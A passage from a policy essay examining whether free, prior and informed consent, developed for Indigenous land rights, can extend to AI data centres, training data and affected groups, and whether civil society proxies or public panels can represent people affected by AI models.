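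Communities also disagree among themselves, and a company can take advantage of this by talking to whoever is most willing. During the development of a palm oil plantation in Indonesia, women in the community of Desa Mekar Jaya said they had never heard of FPIC, because only men had taken part in the consultation. This is difficult to correct from outside because FPIC requires the company to respect the community's own way of making decisions, which may be what excludes women. IHRB wants companies to make sure that women are included, and the OECD asks for special attention to them, but neither resolves what a company should do if the elders object.

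### Is consent a veto?

Lawyers, companies and governments still dispute whether an Indigenous people can stop a project by refusing consent. Much of the dispute is over the wording of Articles 19 and 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent. On a narrow reading, a state must try in good faith to obtain consent but may go ahead without it. Article 10 is firmer and prohibits relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent.

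Governments that reject a veto usually appeal to the interests of everyone else. IHRB reports that when Saami herders in northern Sweden objected to a wind farm on their reindeer lands, the Swedish government replied that renewable energy had to take priority. The argument has some force because a wind farm may benefit millions of people and the herders are few. But the same reasoning would justify nearly any project on the land of nearly any small people, and a right to self-determination exists mainly to protect them from it.

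IHRB insists that consent includes the right to say no. The argument for this is practical as well as legal, because a company that can proceed anyway has little reason to show the community its other plans or improve its offer. The PKKP never saw the three plans that would have saved the shelters, and a company that needed their agreement would have had a strong reason to show them.

A middle position makes how binding a refusal is depend on the project's effects. The Saramaka judgment requires consent for major projects with profound effects, and the OECD sees no need to seek FPIC where a project does not affect Indigenous peoples' rights. This is sensible in principle, but under the OECD's guidance the company often judges how serious the effects are, through its own due diligence, so it could avoid a veto by concluding that it did not need consent. Wilson lists when FPIC should imply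 a veto among the questions that researchers and standards bodies have yet to settle.

IHRB says that a people can withdraw its consent at any stage, while the OECD says that it should not do so "arbitrarily". A company that has spent a billion dollars on a mine has a fair complaint if the community withdraws without a reason. But IHRB also ties reconsideration to changes in the project or new information, and withdrawing for those reasons would not be arbitrary. The archaeologists' findings at Juukan Gorge would have given the PKKP enough reason to withdraw consent if they had held that right.

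## Can consent methods carry over to a general-purpose model?

Four conditions helped the Mirarr's veto over Jabiluka: the lease had mapped boundaries, the Mirarr had institutions that could speak for them, nobody had yet mined the ore, and a contract let them refuse.

A job applicant whom a model marks down has none of these advantages. But a general-purpose model also needs data centers and training data, and the people affected by those are sometimes in much the same position as the Mirarr.

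### Six conditions

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) requires an area with boundaries people can identify, and the uses of a general-purpose model have none. A data centre does have a physical boundary, although its effects extend along the river it draws on and the power lines that supply it. Training data is also bounded, because the developer holds the files and could in principle list them. An archive of songs from one valley is easy to mark off, but a copy of most of the public web includes nearly everyone.

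Someone also has to be able to give or refuse consent for the group. Many Indigenous peoples have councils or assemblies that can do this, but people who contribute data seldom have an equivalent. Reddit is a partial exception. Ajmani and colleagues mention that its moderators made more than 8,000 communities private in protest at the company's data dealings with AI firms. The moderators could act together, even if the members whose posts were at stake had never elected them, but job applicants have no one in a comparable role.

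Consent has to come before the decision. For a building, that means before the government approves the site. A developer that has already copied data can no longer get consent before copying it, but the developer decides again whether to use the data each time it trains a new model. Each employer that considers buying a hiring tool also makes its own decision, long after the developer's.

Consent methods depend on a group having some real power to refuse. A people with a legal right over land can go to court, and a people with its own archive can withhold its files. But nobody can easily withhold what is already on the public web. A job applicant can refuse an AI hiring tool only by not applying, and a pupil cannot refuse an AI tutor if the school makes it compulsory.

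An agreement also requires a benefit to share. A data centre's operator can pay rent or a portion of its revenue, and a developer can pay speakers of a language for recordings or build tools in that language. A hiring tool mostly benefits the employer, and an applicant it rejects gets nothing that would make an agreement worthwhile.

Finally, the two sides have to stay in touch, because otherwise nobody can check that the company is keeping to the conditions. A data centre stands for decades, and an agreement over data can last as long if it covers later models. Staying in touch is harder with an applicant, who may encounter the tool only once.

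| Condition | Data centres and other sites | Training data | Later uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded area | Mostly, though effects on water and power spread | Yes for one archive, no for a copy of the web | No |
| A known collective with its own institutions | Often | For some peoples and organised communities | Rarely |
| A decision not yet taken | Until the authorities approve the site | For new collections and for the next model | When a deployer is about to buy |
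| A real power to refuse | Where law or contract gives one | For data the group still holds | Seldom |
| A benefit to share | Yes, such as rent | Yes, such as fees or tools in the language | For some users, hardly ever for people the system rejects |
| A lasting relationship | Yes | If the agreement covers later models | Seldom |

These six conditions determine whether consent can work, not who is entitled to it. A farming town next to a data centre may meet all six and still have no right to FPIC. An Indigenous people keeps that right even if a company finds it hard to work out whom to ask.

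### The Anacé and the data centre at Caucaia

The best-documented test at a physical site is in Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil. The Anacé people traditionally occupy areas in two municipalities near the state capital, Fortaleza (Levi, 2026, *Povo Anacé denuncia violações de direitos com instalação de data center*). In Caucaia, one of the two municipalities, the Brazilian company Omnia is building a large data centre for ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The site is two kilometres from the Cauípe Lagoon, and the Cauípe River runs through all of the Anacé's territory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil*. The Anacé worry about how much water the centre will use.

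People of Color in Tech's *An Indigenous Group In Brazil Is Planning To Take TikTok To Court* (2025) reports that the authorities did not consult the Anacé, because they do not officially own the land. This is a poor reason, since Brazil has ratified the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, which protects peoples' rights over lands they traditionally occupy, even if the state has not given them title. Many Indigenous peoples are still waiting for title, so consulting only owners would leave out those with the least protection.

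The Anacé brought a formal complaint about the data centre to federal authorities in late August 2025 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Brazil*, 2025). Construction began anyway in January 2026. In July a mission from Brazil's National Human Rights Council heard Anacé communities in Pirapora, Cauípe and Taba dos Anacé (Brasil de Fato, *Missão do Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos investiga impactos socioambientais e territoriais*, 2026). On 10 September federal prosecutors announced that they and the federal public defenders had gone to court. They want the operating licence withheld until the Anacé have been consulted and a full environmental impact study has been completed (Monteiro, *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok*, 2026). The state had approved the project through a simplified procedure.

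The suit asks the court to stop the centre from operating but does not ask it to halt construction. Omnia's local director therefore called the demands additional requests that did not prevent construction, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (2026). By then the structure of the first of two main buildings was complete, and Omnia still planned to open in July 2027. *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok* (Fischer, 2026) reports that four civil society groups asked for work to stop at once. If construction continues and the prosecutors win, the Anacé will be consulted about a finished data centre. They could still win limits on water or noise, but consultation at that point could hardly change where the centre is or whether it exists.

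The project's financing has since been delayed, though not because of the complaint. Ximenes (2026) reported in *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa após restrição* on 3 December 2026 that banks had missed their November target for completing a US$1.2 billion loan to Omnia. The United States had begun to require licences before Brazilian companies could buy the most advanced chips, and some banks that had already approved the credit were reviewing the regulatory risk. Construction was continuing quickly. Banks can evidently reopen a decision when new information arrives, as companies are expected to do under FPIC. A lender could similarly pause over a missing consultation. Under the International Finance Corporation's rules, for example, some projects need consent before they can go ahead.

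The case is weaker as a guide to benefit-sharing. ByteDance says the data centre will serve TikTok only in markets outside Brazil, the United States, Europe and China, so the Anacé would not get a faster app from it. ByteDance also says it is not building the centre to train AI. The dispute therefore shows how consent works for the kind of data centre that general-purpose models need, but not how it would work for a model itself.

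It does show where a developer would have influence. Developers often rent computing power from companies like Omnia, and ByteDance had contracted for all of the centre's initial capacity. A tenant of that size can refuse to sign until the operator has talked to the people nearby, even though it could say that consultation is the landlord's job. Its best chance to insist is before it signs, because the operator can then use the signed contract to borrow money and start building.

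In late 2024 the investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a proposed complex of data centres in northern Alberta, Canada, meant for AI from the start. In January 2025 Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected in an open letter to Alberta's premier that the plan was going ahead without consultation and could harm the Nation's water and treaty rights. Canadian governments have a legal duty to consult First Nations before making decisions that could affect those rights, but the duty usually doesn't give them a veto. Sunshine objected before anything was built, when changing or refusing the plan would have been far easier than in Caucaia. The Anacé may also get a chance to object before construction, since Levi reports that a developer has announced another project in their municipality.

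### Recordings, languages and the CARE principles

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is best known for its application to land, but the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also covers culture. Article 31 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and Article 11 requires states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without FPIC. A collection of recorded stories can fall under both articles.

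Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has shown how consent can work for such data. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading phrases. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days, which Te Hiku used to build software that transcribes the language. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian rather than the owner of the recordings. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, and lets others use the data only in ways that respect Māori values and return the benefits to Māori.

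Nearly all of the six conditions hold here. Te Hiku knows what is in the archive and who contributed, and it can refuse to hand over the files. Speakers gain tools for a language that many of their grandparents were punished for speaking at school. Te Hiku also still broadcasts to the same people, who can complain if it breaks its promises.

But Te Hiku can refuse access only to its own archive. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. OpenAI's paper lists nearly 1,400 of those hours as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its ten days. Members of Te Hiku's team objected publicly in 2023 that a company had taken recordings of the language without asking the people it belongs to. Automatic labels are unreliable for small languages, so some of that audio may not have been Māori. If so, OpenAI did not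 know whose speech it had and could not have asked the speakers for consent.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, cover what happens to data after someone has agreed to share it. The name stands for four principles:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data. A developer that trains on an archive might give the community a free transcription tool.
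- **Authority to control:** Indigenous peoples should govern data about them, including who gets access. Te Hiku's licence is an example.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data should be able to show how they are using it to support Indigenous self-determination. A developer would have to report back on what it had built.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first throughout the life of the data, including in later reuse.

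The alliance wrote the CARE principles to complement the FAIR principles for scientific data, which encourage researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive that fully followed FAIR would be ideal for a developer gathering training data, even if the speakers objected to that use. CARE is voluntary and does not settle who has authority when several communities share a language, or when half of its speakers have moved to a city and disagree with the elders at home.

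The New Zealand Human Rights Commission has gone further than most official bodies in applying FPIC to AI. Its *AI and Digital Technologies* (August 2026) treats AI as infrastructure that, like roads or power lines, needs long-term planning and public accountability. In a foreword, Dayle Takitimu, the commission's Indigenous Rights Governance Partner, writes that FPIC is "directly engaged" where AI systems, data practices or digital infrastructure affect Māori rights and interests, which covers far more than land. The commission also calls Māori data sovereignty, meaning Māori authority over Māori data, foundational to any national approach, and cites a Māori AI governance framework from the organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga as a working example.

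The commission bases much of this on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the treaty that Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. Te Tiriti binds the government, and Takitimu argues that the government must engage with Māori in decisions about developing and governing AI. The commission asks private companies to carry out human rights due diligence. It lists the liability of overseas technology providers as something New Zealand still has to consider. So a foreign developer that collects Māori speech from the web would be acting against the commission's advice, but would not necessarily be breaking New Zealand law.

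To narrow this gap, the commission recommends that the government work in partnership with Māori to draw up a national method of assessing AI risks, which would cover private companies as well as public bodies. Māori would then help decide when an assessor must ask for consent, a judgment that the OECD's mining guidance often leaves to the company.

### Can anyone consent to uses nobody has thought of?

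A general-purpose model may later do something other than what a people agreed to. Ajmani and colleagues note that scholars of consent generally agree that uninformed consent is not true consent, and a developer cannot inform anyone about uses it has not imagined. They also cite research finding that broad agreements such as terms of service cannot realistically provide meaningful consent. A licence for "any purpose" has the same problem, even if a tribal council signs it after months of discussion.

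Broad consent has led to disputes even when the possible uses were far fewer than those of a general-purpose model. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University, believing it was for a study of diabetes. The consent form spoke more broadly of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, subjects the Havasupai found stigmatising or contrary to their own account of their origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to settle the dispute and returned the remaining blood. A developer could delete its copy of a recording, but a model already trained on that recording contains no separate sample to remove and return.

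FPIC has never required complete foresight, though, since a community can decide about a mine one phase at a time. IHRB also wants both sides to settle early on what would reopen the question. The same approach could work for an archive. Suppose a people with 400 hours of recorded stories is negotiating with a developer. They might agree on these stages:

1. The developer tests its current model on ten hours of recordings, reports how well it understands the language, and deletes its copy.
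2. If the people's council agrees, the developer uses the rest to train one named model, for transcription only.
3. Before release, speakers try the transcription feature, and the council decides whether the developer may offer it.
4. Any new use, such as generating speech in the storytellers' voices, needs a separate decision.
5. The permission ends when the developer starts to train its next model, unless the council renews it.

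The council decides on the next step after seeing the results of the last one, so it never has to predict everything the model might do.

The fourth stage is the hardest to enforce. Training that improves transcription may also help a model to imitate the language or answer questions about the stories, so the developer cannot confine what the model learns to one task, but it can limit what the product does. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can block requests for a storyteller's voice and watch for attempts to get around the block. If it releases the model for anyone to download, it can only write the restriction into a licence and rely on users to comply. A council would be wise to treat an open release as a different and more serious request.

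Withdrawal also works better for the next model than for one already trained. BigCode, a research collaboration that built a model for writing computer code, let programmers remove their work from its training collection, The Stack, before training began. If a programmer asked later, their work could be left out of future versions. Developers can try to remove the influence of particular material from a trained model, but it is difficult to show that no trace remains, and retraining from scratch is expensive. The council's agreement should therefore define withdrawal: no further copying, deletion of the files, exclusion from the next model, and perhaps a date by which the developer must retire the current one.

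Staged consent will cost much more than copying the web. A mining company may negotiate with one people or a handful, while a developer that wants to cover hundreds of languages might need hundreds of agreements. Some communities would refuse or never answer, and the model would then work poorly for their speakers, including those who wanted it. These are reasons to negotiate sooner and fund the negotiations, or to leave some archives alone. The developer chooses how many collections to use, and the expense of asking many owners does not normally entitle anyone to use a collection without asking.

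Another objection is that a general-purpose model is a single product with users all over the world, so it seems wrong to let one group stop it. For example, people who are losing their speech want a model that can copy a voice. If victims of voice fraud could veto that feature, these patients would lose it, and neither group has a better claim to decide for the other. A mine is different because the land belongs, by law or custom, to the people who are refusing.

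This objection is convincing against a veto over the whole model, but a people that refuses to share its recordings is not asking for that veto. The developer can still release the model in Spanish or Swahili. A group can refuse only the use of what it has a claim to, such as an archive, a piece of land or its members' voices. A right of refusal cannot settle whether a hiring tool should rank applicants in general, because no single group has that kind of claim over the decision.

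### A right, a procedure or a lesson

The OECD already connects AI to the consent standards of the extractive industries, but only in an endnote to its 2026 AI guidance. The endnote quotes official commentary that companies should pay special attention to harms to people at heightened risk, including Indigenous peoples. For practical advice, the commentary refers companies to other OECD guidance, including what the guidance for mining, oil and gas says about FPIC. Developers therefore cannot reasonably dismiss FPIC as irrelevant to responsible AI. But the endnote does not explain what a company should do when the project is a dataset.

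The OECD allows very large companies to consult at a higher level, but this also works poorly for consent. Findings about what pupils think of AI tutors may carry over from one product to another, but an agreement with one Māori iwi, or tribe, doesn't show whether the Saami would agree.

FPIC carries over in full, as a right, where a developer's activity affects something that Indigenous or tribal peoples already have a right to control. This includes data centres that affect their lands and waters, and datasets made from their cultural heritage. Downstream uses can also require FPIC. If a government wanted to use a model to make decisions about Indigenous children in care, Article 19 of the UN declaration would apply to the decision to use it. That duty falls on the government as deployer, but the developer should not make it harder to meet by hiding how the model works.

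Developers can use consent procedures with other organised groups, though these groups have no right to withhold consent. A writers' union, a patients' association or the moderators of a large forum can negotiate, and a developer can borrow most of the steps used to seek consent for a mine, such as paying for the group's advisers and showing it more than one plan. The outcome would bind the developer only if the developer signed a contract or the group had some other source of power. Hollywood's writers, for example, could withhold their work, and they went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

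Collective consent methods don't carry over to scattered people such as job applicants and future fraud victims, because people who don't know that they form a group can't consent as one. A developer can still ask some of them before it decides, show them the options it rejected and tell them what it did with their answers. It should call this consultation, because calling it consent would mean claiming permission that nobody had given.

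### Would wider use weaken an Indigenous right?

Extending FPIC to everyone a model affects, as some people would like, risks making the term mean much less. FPIC rests on self-determination, which belongs to peoples, and a billion separate users are not a people with its own government. A company asked to get FPIC from all of them would probably add a checkbox to its terms of service. It could then offer the Anacé the same checkbox and claim to be treating everyone equally. IHRB already warns against treating Indigenous peoples as stakeholders, because it reduces them from decision-makers to one voice among many.

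The arguments for extending free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) beyond Indigenous peoples support giving other groups better protection, but that protection does not have to be called FPIC. Supporters can point to the voluntary land standards that already extend it. They can also argue that other people have interests worth protecting, and that Indigenous peoples lose nothing when a company treats a farming town or a writers' union well. Strong procedures might even become easier to defend if more people benefited from them. But a law could protect these other groups under a different name, for example by letting a forum refuse to license its members' posts or letting patients control their recorded voices.

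Keeping the name for Indigenous and tribal peoples has its own risk, because companies may read it as a rule about land alone. A developer could carefully consult the people who live beside a river about a data centre there, yet copy recordings of them without consulting them. The UN declaration covers both, and the same community may have to negotiate over both with different companies at different times.

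## Can civil society groups and experts speak for affected people?

A developer cannot get collective consent from job applicants or future fraud victims, but it can consult some of them. Companies often talk to others instead, such as a digital rights group or a professor. The UN Guiding Principles allow this where consulting affected people directly is "not possible".

### What "not possible" could mean

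The UN does not explain in its commentary on Principle 18 when direct consultation becomes impossible, but in its guide to interpreting the principles it gives the example of small and medium-sized companies, many of which face "legitimate financial, geographical or other constraints".

In its guide to stakeholder engagement, BSR instead justifies the exception by the number of people that technology products can affect. The UN applies the exception to companies with few resources, but a company whose products reach so many people can usually afford to consult some of them. The large number only means that a developer can't consult everyone. A clothing company can likewise interview some of the workers in its suppliers' factories without interviewing them all.

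Developers of popular chatbots can also message their users. Microsoft said it had discussed with experts how technology companies can meet their responsibility to consult rights-holders directly when they have "hundreds of millions (or even billions) of them". It then paid for a paper on how to do so. *Legitimate and Meaningful* (Allison-Hope and Natour, 2014) suggests that companies use their own platforms to survey users, identify those most at risk and ask them which organisations represent them.

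Suppose that one user in a thousand knows they lost a job opportunity because an employer's AI tool marked them down. A message to a million users would reach about 1,000 of these people. If 2% of them replied, the developer would have about 20 people to interview. They could describe what happened to them, although they would not be a representative sample of rejected applicants. This method can also reach affected people who never used the hiring tool, because they may use the same developer's chatbot.

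A survey of users would miss people who do not use the developer's products, do not know that a model affected them, or are afraid to answer. Allison-Hope and Natour warn that the most vulnerable users may avoid a survey about human rights because replying could put them at further risk.

A developer should therefore judge separately for each group whether direct consultation is possible. It could reasonably decide that it cannot safely question dissidents in a police state, but that would not be a reason to avoid consulting mathematics teachers in Ohio. If its assessment listed each group it had reached only through a proxy and explained why, readers could judge whether the exception applied.

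### BSR's assessment of the generative AI value chain

BSR's February 2025 assessment drew mainly on experts. It excluded suppliers of hardware and infrastructure, so it didn't cover people who live near data centres. BSR identified possible harms using a list of international human rights instruments, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The list omits the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, one of the main sources of the right to free, prior and informed consent.

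BSR writes that an assessment like this should meaningfully engage the people affected, especially vulnerable groups. For this one, it interviewed people from industry and outside experts, including technical specialists, responsible AI practitioners and digital rights organisations. BSR's account of whom it consulted does not mention rejected applicants, data labellers or people depicted in deepfakes.

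BSR notes that the technology may affect billions of people, but the main reason it gives for choosing experts is the assessment's purpose, which was to work out how each kind of company is connected to each harm and which companies would owe a remedy. Academics and digital rights specialists are well suited to those questions, but their suitability doesn't show that consulting the people affected was impossible.

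BSR also drew on unpublished human rights assessments of generative AI products that it had carried out over the previous two years. Those assessments may have included interviews with affected people, but readers cannot check who those people were, what they said or which products they discussed. BSR regrets that so few assessments of AI have been published in full, and it hoped that publishing this one would encourage other companies to be more open.

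BSR reports that ranking harms by severity was difficult, and that estimating their likelihood was less informative for the whole chain than for a single product. It discussed companies' responsibility for harms, and their leverage over one another, only in general terms.

The method works well for tracing how a harm comes about. BSR's *Human Rights Across the GenAI Value Chain* (2025), a slide presentation of the assessment, gives the example of a chatbot that tells taxpayers the wrong filing dates. The training data may have lacked the dates, and the model's developer may have trained it in a way that made it less accurate. The firm that built the chatbot may have skipped further training to launch sooner, and the deployer may not have told users to check the answers. Experts can identify these possible causes without consulting taxpayers.

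They are less likely to know how a missed deadline affects a self-employed cleaner, whether she would know whom to complain to, or what would put things right for her. BSR's assessment is therefore good evidence about which harms are plausible and which companies could prevent them, but weak evidence about how common or serious those harms are. It also cannot show whether affected people would have chosen the same priorities. BSR's recommendations in the presentation include "more collaboration with affected stakeholders".

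### What makes someone a representative?

An expert can supply knowledge without representing anyone. But if a company treats a civil society group's views as those of "users" or "applicants", it is relying on the group to represent them. Political theorists have developed several tests of whether a group represents people.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin examined two formal tests of representation. *Authorisation* means that the people represented gave someone the right to act for them. *Accountability* means that the representative has to answer to them afterwards, and that they can remove her. Pitkin thought neither was enough, because neither covers how a representative should behave in office. A union official who ignores her members could pass both tests until the next election. For Pitkin, representing people also means acting in their interests and responding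 to their wishes.

Few of the people a model affects have elected anyone to talk to its developer, so Michael Saward's theory of representation suits them better than one based on elections. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), he treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience, and asks whether the people it concerns accept it. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented many people in Africa who had not asked him to. On Saward's view, the lack of an election does not by itself invalidate such a claim, but the people it concerns need a real chance to accept or reject it.

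In an impact assessment, it is often the company, rather than the proxy, that claims the proxy speaks for affected people. A digital rights group may say only that it knows about hiring software, but the company may report that it has "heard from applicants". If the company does not publish the group's name, no applicant can object. Even a rejected applicant whom the company invites to a meeting becomes a proxy if the company treats her as speaking for all applicants.

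In *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), Jennifer Rubenstein describes surrogates who hold powerful organisations to account on behalf of people too weak to do so themselves. Surrogates do this by setting standards, gathering information or imposing penalties. She regards this as second best, partly because the people concerned may have no control over the surrogate. In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), she argues that international aid organisations often should not be judged as representatives, and that it may matter more whether they misuse their power.

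| Proxy | Who authorises it? | To whom does it answer? | Can affected people reject its claim? | What power does it have over a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital rights group | Its founders and board | Board and donors, sometimes members | Only if they learn that it spoke for them | Publicity and lawsuits |
| Trade union | Its members | Its members | Members can, but other workers have no vote | Bargaining and strikes, where it has members |
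| Indigenous governing body | The people, under their own rules | The people | Yes, if its procedures are open to them | Rights over land and heritage, and control of its own archives |
| Academic expert | Usually nobody except the company that invited her | Her university and other researchers | Rarely | Publishing her findings |

The digital rights group does badly on Pitkin's two formal tests, but it may be a good surrogate because it can sue the developer or embarrass it in the press. To meet Saward's test, the group could publish what it told the developer and invite applicants' groups to disagree.

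Trade unions represent their own members best. But when an employer is choosing a hiring tool, the union represents current employees, who may be competing with outside applicants for the same vacancies. A union of data labellers would represent them well on working conditions, although many labellers work alone through online platforms and have no union.

An Indigenous governing body exercises its people's own right when it decides about their land or recordings, so it is not acting as a proxy. It becomes a proxy if a company asks it how a hiring tool treats individual members, some of whom may live in a distant city and never attend its meetings.

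Academics are the weakest representatives of affected people, though they may know the most. If an academic reports that a model gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment, other researchers can check her data. But she needs evidence from applicants to claim that they would accept this scoring in return for a faster answer.

The Danish guidance recommends snowballing for finding people to consult. Allison-Hope and Natour say it can also show whom affected people see as their legitimate representatives. One of their interviewees warned that even a mayor may not reflect the range of views in a community. In some countries, the government set up or supports the best-organised groups, so they are doubtful representatives of people it is abusing.

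### The same few organisations

Civil society groups that could represent affected people well may not have time to reply. BSR's *Effective Engagement with Technology Companies* (2024), which draws on consultations with companies and civil society groups, reports that some groups receive more requests than they can handle and have lost faith in these requests because so little results from them. Many also have funding to work on an issue for only a limited time. Company staff who deal with these groups are often overstretched too.

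Some companies have responded by setting up advisory councils, whose members learn how the company works and can then answer sensitive or technical questions. This saves time, but BSR finds that companies rarely invite small or local organisations to join. Council members also become more useful as they learn, which gives the company less reason to consult other groups.

The professional circle seems small. BSR's 2025 assessment acknowledges input from ten people outside BSR. Three worked for Google or OpenAI, and four for the Center for Democracy & Technology or the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, both well-known digital rights organisations. Another was Dunstan Allison-Hope, who co-wrote the 2014 paper with help from the Center for Democracy & Technology. The acknowledgements are not a list of interviewees, and these people know the subject well. But the same circle is unlikely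 to regularly notice harms that its members have never come across.

Companies often ask groups to sign confidentiality agreements before discussing an unreleased product. BSR accepts that companies legitimately want to protect trade secrets and that confidentiality can make both sides more candid. But an overly broad agreement can stop a group from consulting colleagues or campaigning on related issues, and some groups refuse to sign any agreement. A broad agreement also makes the group a worse representative, because the group cannot ask affected people what they think of the plan or tell them afterwards what it said. A narrower agreement could cover technical details, expire at launch and let the group discuss the likely effects with the people it speaks for.

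Legal risk narrows the choice further because, according to BSR, companies' lawyers typically do not let staff engage with any organisation that is suing the company. A group therefore loses its place in the consultation just when it starts to act as an effective surrogate, in Rubenstein's terms. The lawyers' caution is understandable, since a remark in a meeting could become evidence. But an assessor working for the company could at least read the group's court filings and include its claims in the assessment.

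### Money and dependence

Civil society groups often feel that they are giving companies free consulting, and BSR recommends that companies consider paying them. Many groups would rather not take the money because they fear losing their independence. BSR reports that groups that do take it sometimes censor themselves for fear of losing the funding.

Civil society groups can depend on the companies they advise even if they refuse payment, as Internews' *Private Tech Sector Engagement with Global Civil Society* (2022) shows. Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media, interviewed 30 experts across 24 countries and published findings on 15 of them. Some organisations had become "trusted partners" of social media companies, which gave them direct access to company staff. The companies did not pay these organisations for their advice, but many still avoided antagonising the companies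 for fear of losing that access and the other support that came with it. Internews also found that the companies did not disclose how they chose these partners, and that the selection divided organisations within a country.

Companies could reduce this dependence by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body decide who receives grants. The grants would then not depend on pleasing any one company, although companies could still stop contributing. Companies could also publish how they choose their partners, which would cost them very little.

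### Whose countries get a hearing

Internews found that companies' attention to a country seemed to follow its market size and its coverage in the international media. Smaller countries whose people don't speak European languages fared worst, even where millions of people used the companies' services. Global meetings were often held only in English, as were the two largest digital rights conferences, where many relationships between companies and civil society begin. Many local groups could not afford to attend these conferences.

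These interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and mostly concerned social media, so they do not show how AI developers behave. Internews also chose people who already worked on digital rights, and it acknowledges that an hour with each was not enough to cover everything. But BSR, which also heard from companies, similarly concluded in 2024 that groups outside Europe and the United States often get less access. An AI developer that uses a social media company's contact list will probably miss the same groups.

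Inviting more groups from poorer countries would help, but their funding can affect which issues they raise. Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from Resisting Big Tech Power in Southeast Asia* compares campaigns about online platforms in Myanmar, Thailand and Cambodia. It reports that most money for such work comes from Western donors, and that demands matching Western priorities have greater appeal. A Cambodian group might therefore find it easier to get attention for election disinformation than for a translation tool that fails in Khmer.

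### When a proxy is the better choice

Talking to a company is dangerous for some people. BSR describes "hidden groups", such as undocumented migrants and victims of sexual assault, who may need to stay out of sight and so may not speak up for their rights. An organisation they trust can report their experiences without naming them. Allison-Hope and Natour found that people at risk often avoid open community meetings for fear of reprisals, so a company that insisted on direct contact might hear only from people at lower risk.

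But consulting a proxy instead of affected people may simply shift the danger to the proxy. Internews points out that civil society groups are often targets of surveillance and violence themselves, and that companies are likely to depend on them most in the countries where these threats are worst. Before asking a group for help, a company should agree with it on how they will communicate, what records the company will keep and whether the company will name the group in a report.

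Proxies also have knowledge that no single affected person has. A legal aid organisation can compare hundreds of asylum interviews and notice that a translation tool repeatedly mistranslates the same dialect. BSR notes that immigrant rights groups can help companies understand how technology works at a border, even if they are not experts on the technology. But one group rarely has all the knowledge a company needs. Allison-Hope and Natour heard from several people that human rights and technology organisations had little contact with each other, and suggest that companies bring both kinds of expert into the same consultation.

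Organisations can also stay involved after an affected person's problem has ended. Once a job applicant has found work and moved on, a union or campaign group can still check whether the developer did what it promised two years ago. But long relationships can become too comfortable. Allison-Hope and Natour value the trust that companies and outsiders build in forums such as the Global Network Initiative, but warn that members may drift towards groupthink and lose touch with the people whose rights are at stake. A forum could limit this by replacing some members regularly and asking affected people to review its advice.

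Proxies and affected people sometimes disagree, as BSR found when it worked with several technology companies in Myanmar. The local people it consulted mostly welcomed the prospect of foreign investment and talked about the opportunities, while international organisations were mostly sceptical and talked about the risks. Allison-Hope and Natour think rights-holders' views should ultimately prevail, but that intermediaries may know about dangers that rights-holders do not. The sceptics had reason to worry, since Facebook later ignored local groups' warnings about hate speech in the country.

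The best way to handle such a disagreement is to separate how likely a harm is from whether the benefits are worth the risk. International experts may be better at judging the likelihood, but the people who would live with the risk have the stronger claim to decide whether the benefits justify it. In Myanmar, the companies could have explained the international groups' fears to local people, described how they would address those fears, and asked again.

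## Can public panels or simulated people stand in for those affected?

A developer that finds civil society groups too few or too busy can instead survey a thousand members of the public about how its model should behave, or ask a language model to answer as a thousand invented people would. Both methods are quick and produce clear percentages. But an impact assessment needs to find out how the model affects the people most at risk, and a typical member of the public may know little about that.

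### What developers have asked the public

In an early exercise in June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, asked people to compare pairs of AI risks and add their own. OpenAI was the "committed audience" for the results, according to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Later that year, CIP and Anthropic trained a model on rules that the public had voted for (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

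Four more exercises followed. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's views with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project ran a series of Global Dialogues during 2025, which it reviews in *Democracy and AI*. Anthropic interviewed its users for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Three months later, it released a survey of the American public that included people who don't use AI (Anthropic, 2026).

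| Exercise | Participants | Task | Named change to a model or its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 adults in the United States | Vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest others | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank four answers to each prompt and explain why | Some revisions to the Model Spec |
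| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries, in six rounds | Discuss hopes, fears and trade-offs | None |
| Anthropic's interviews, December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Tell an AI interviewer what they want from AI and what they fear | None |
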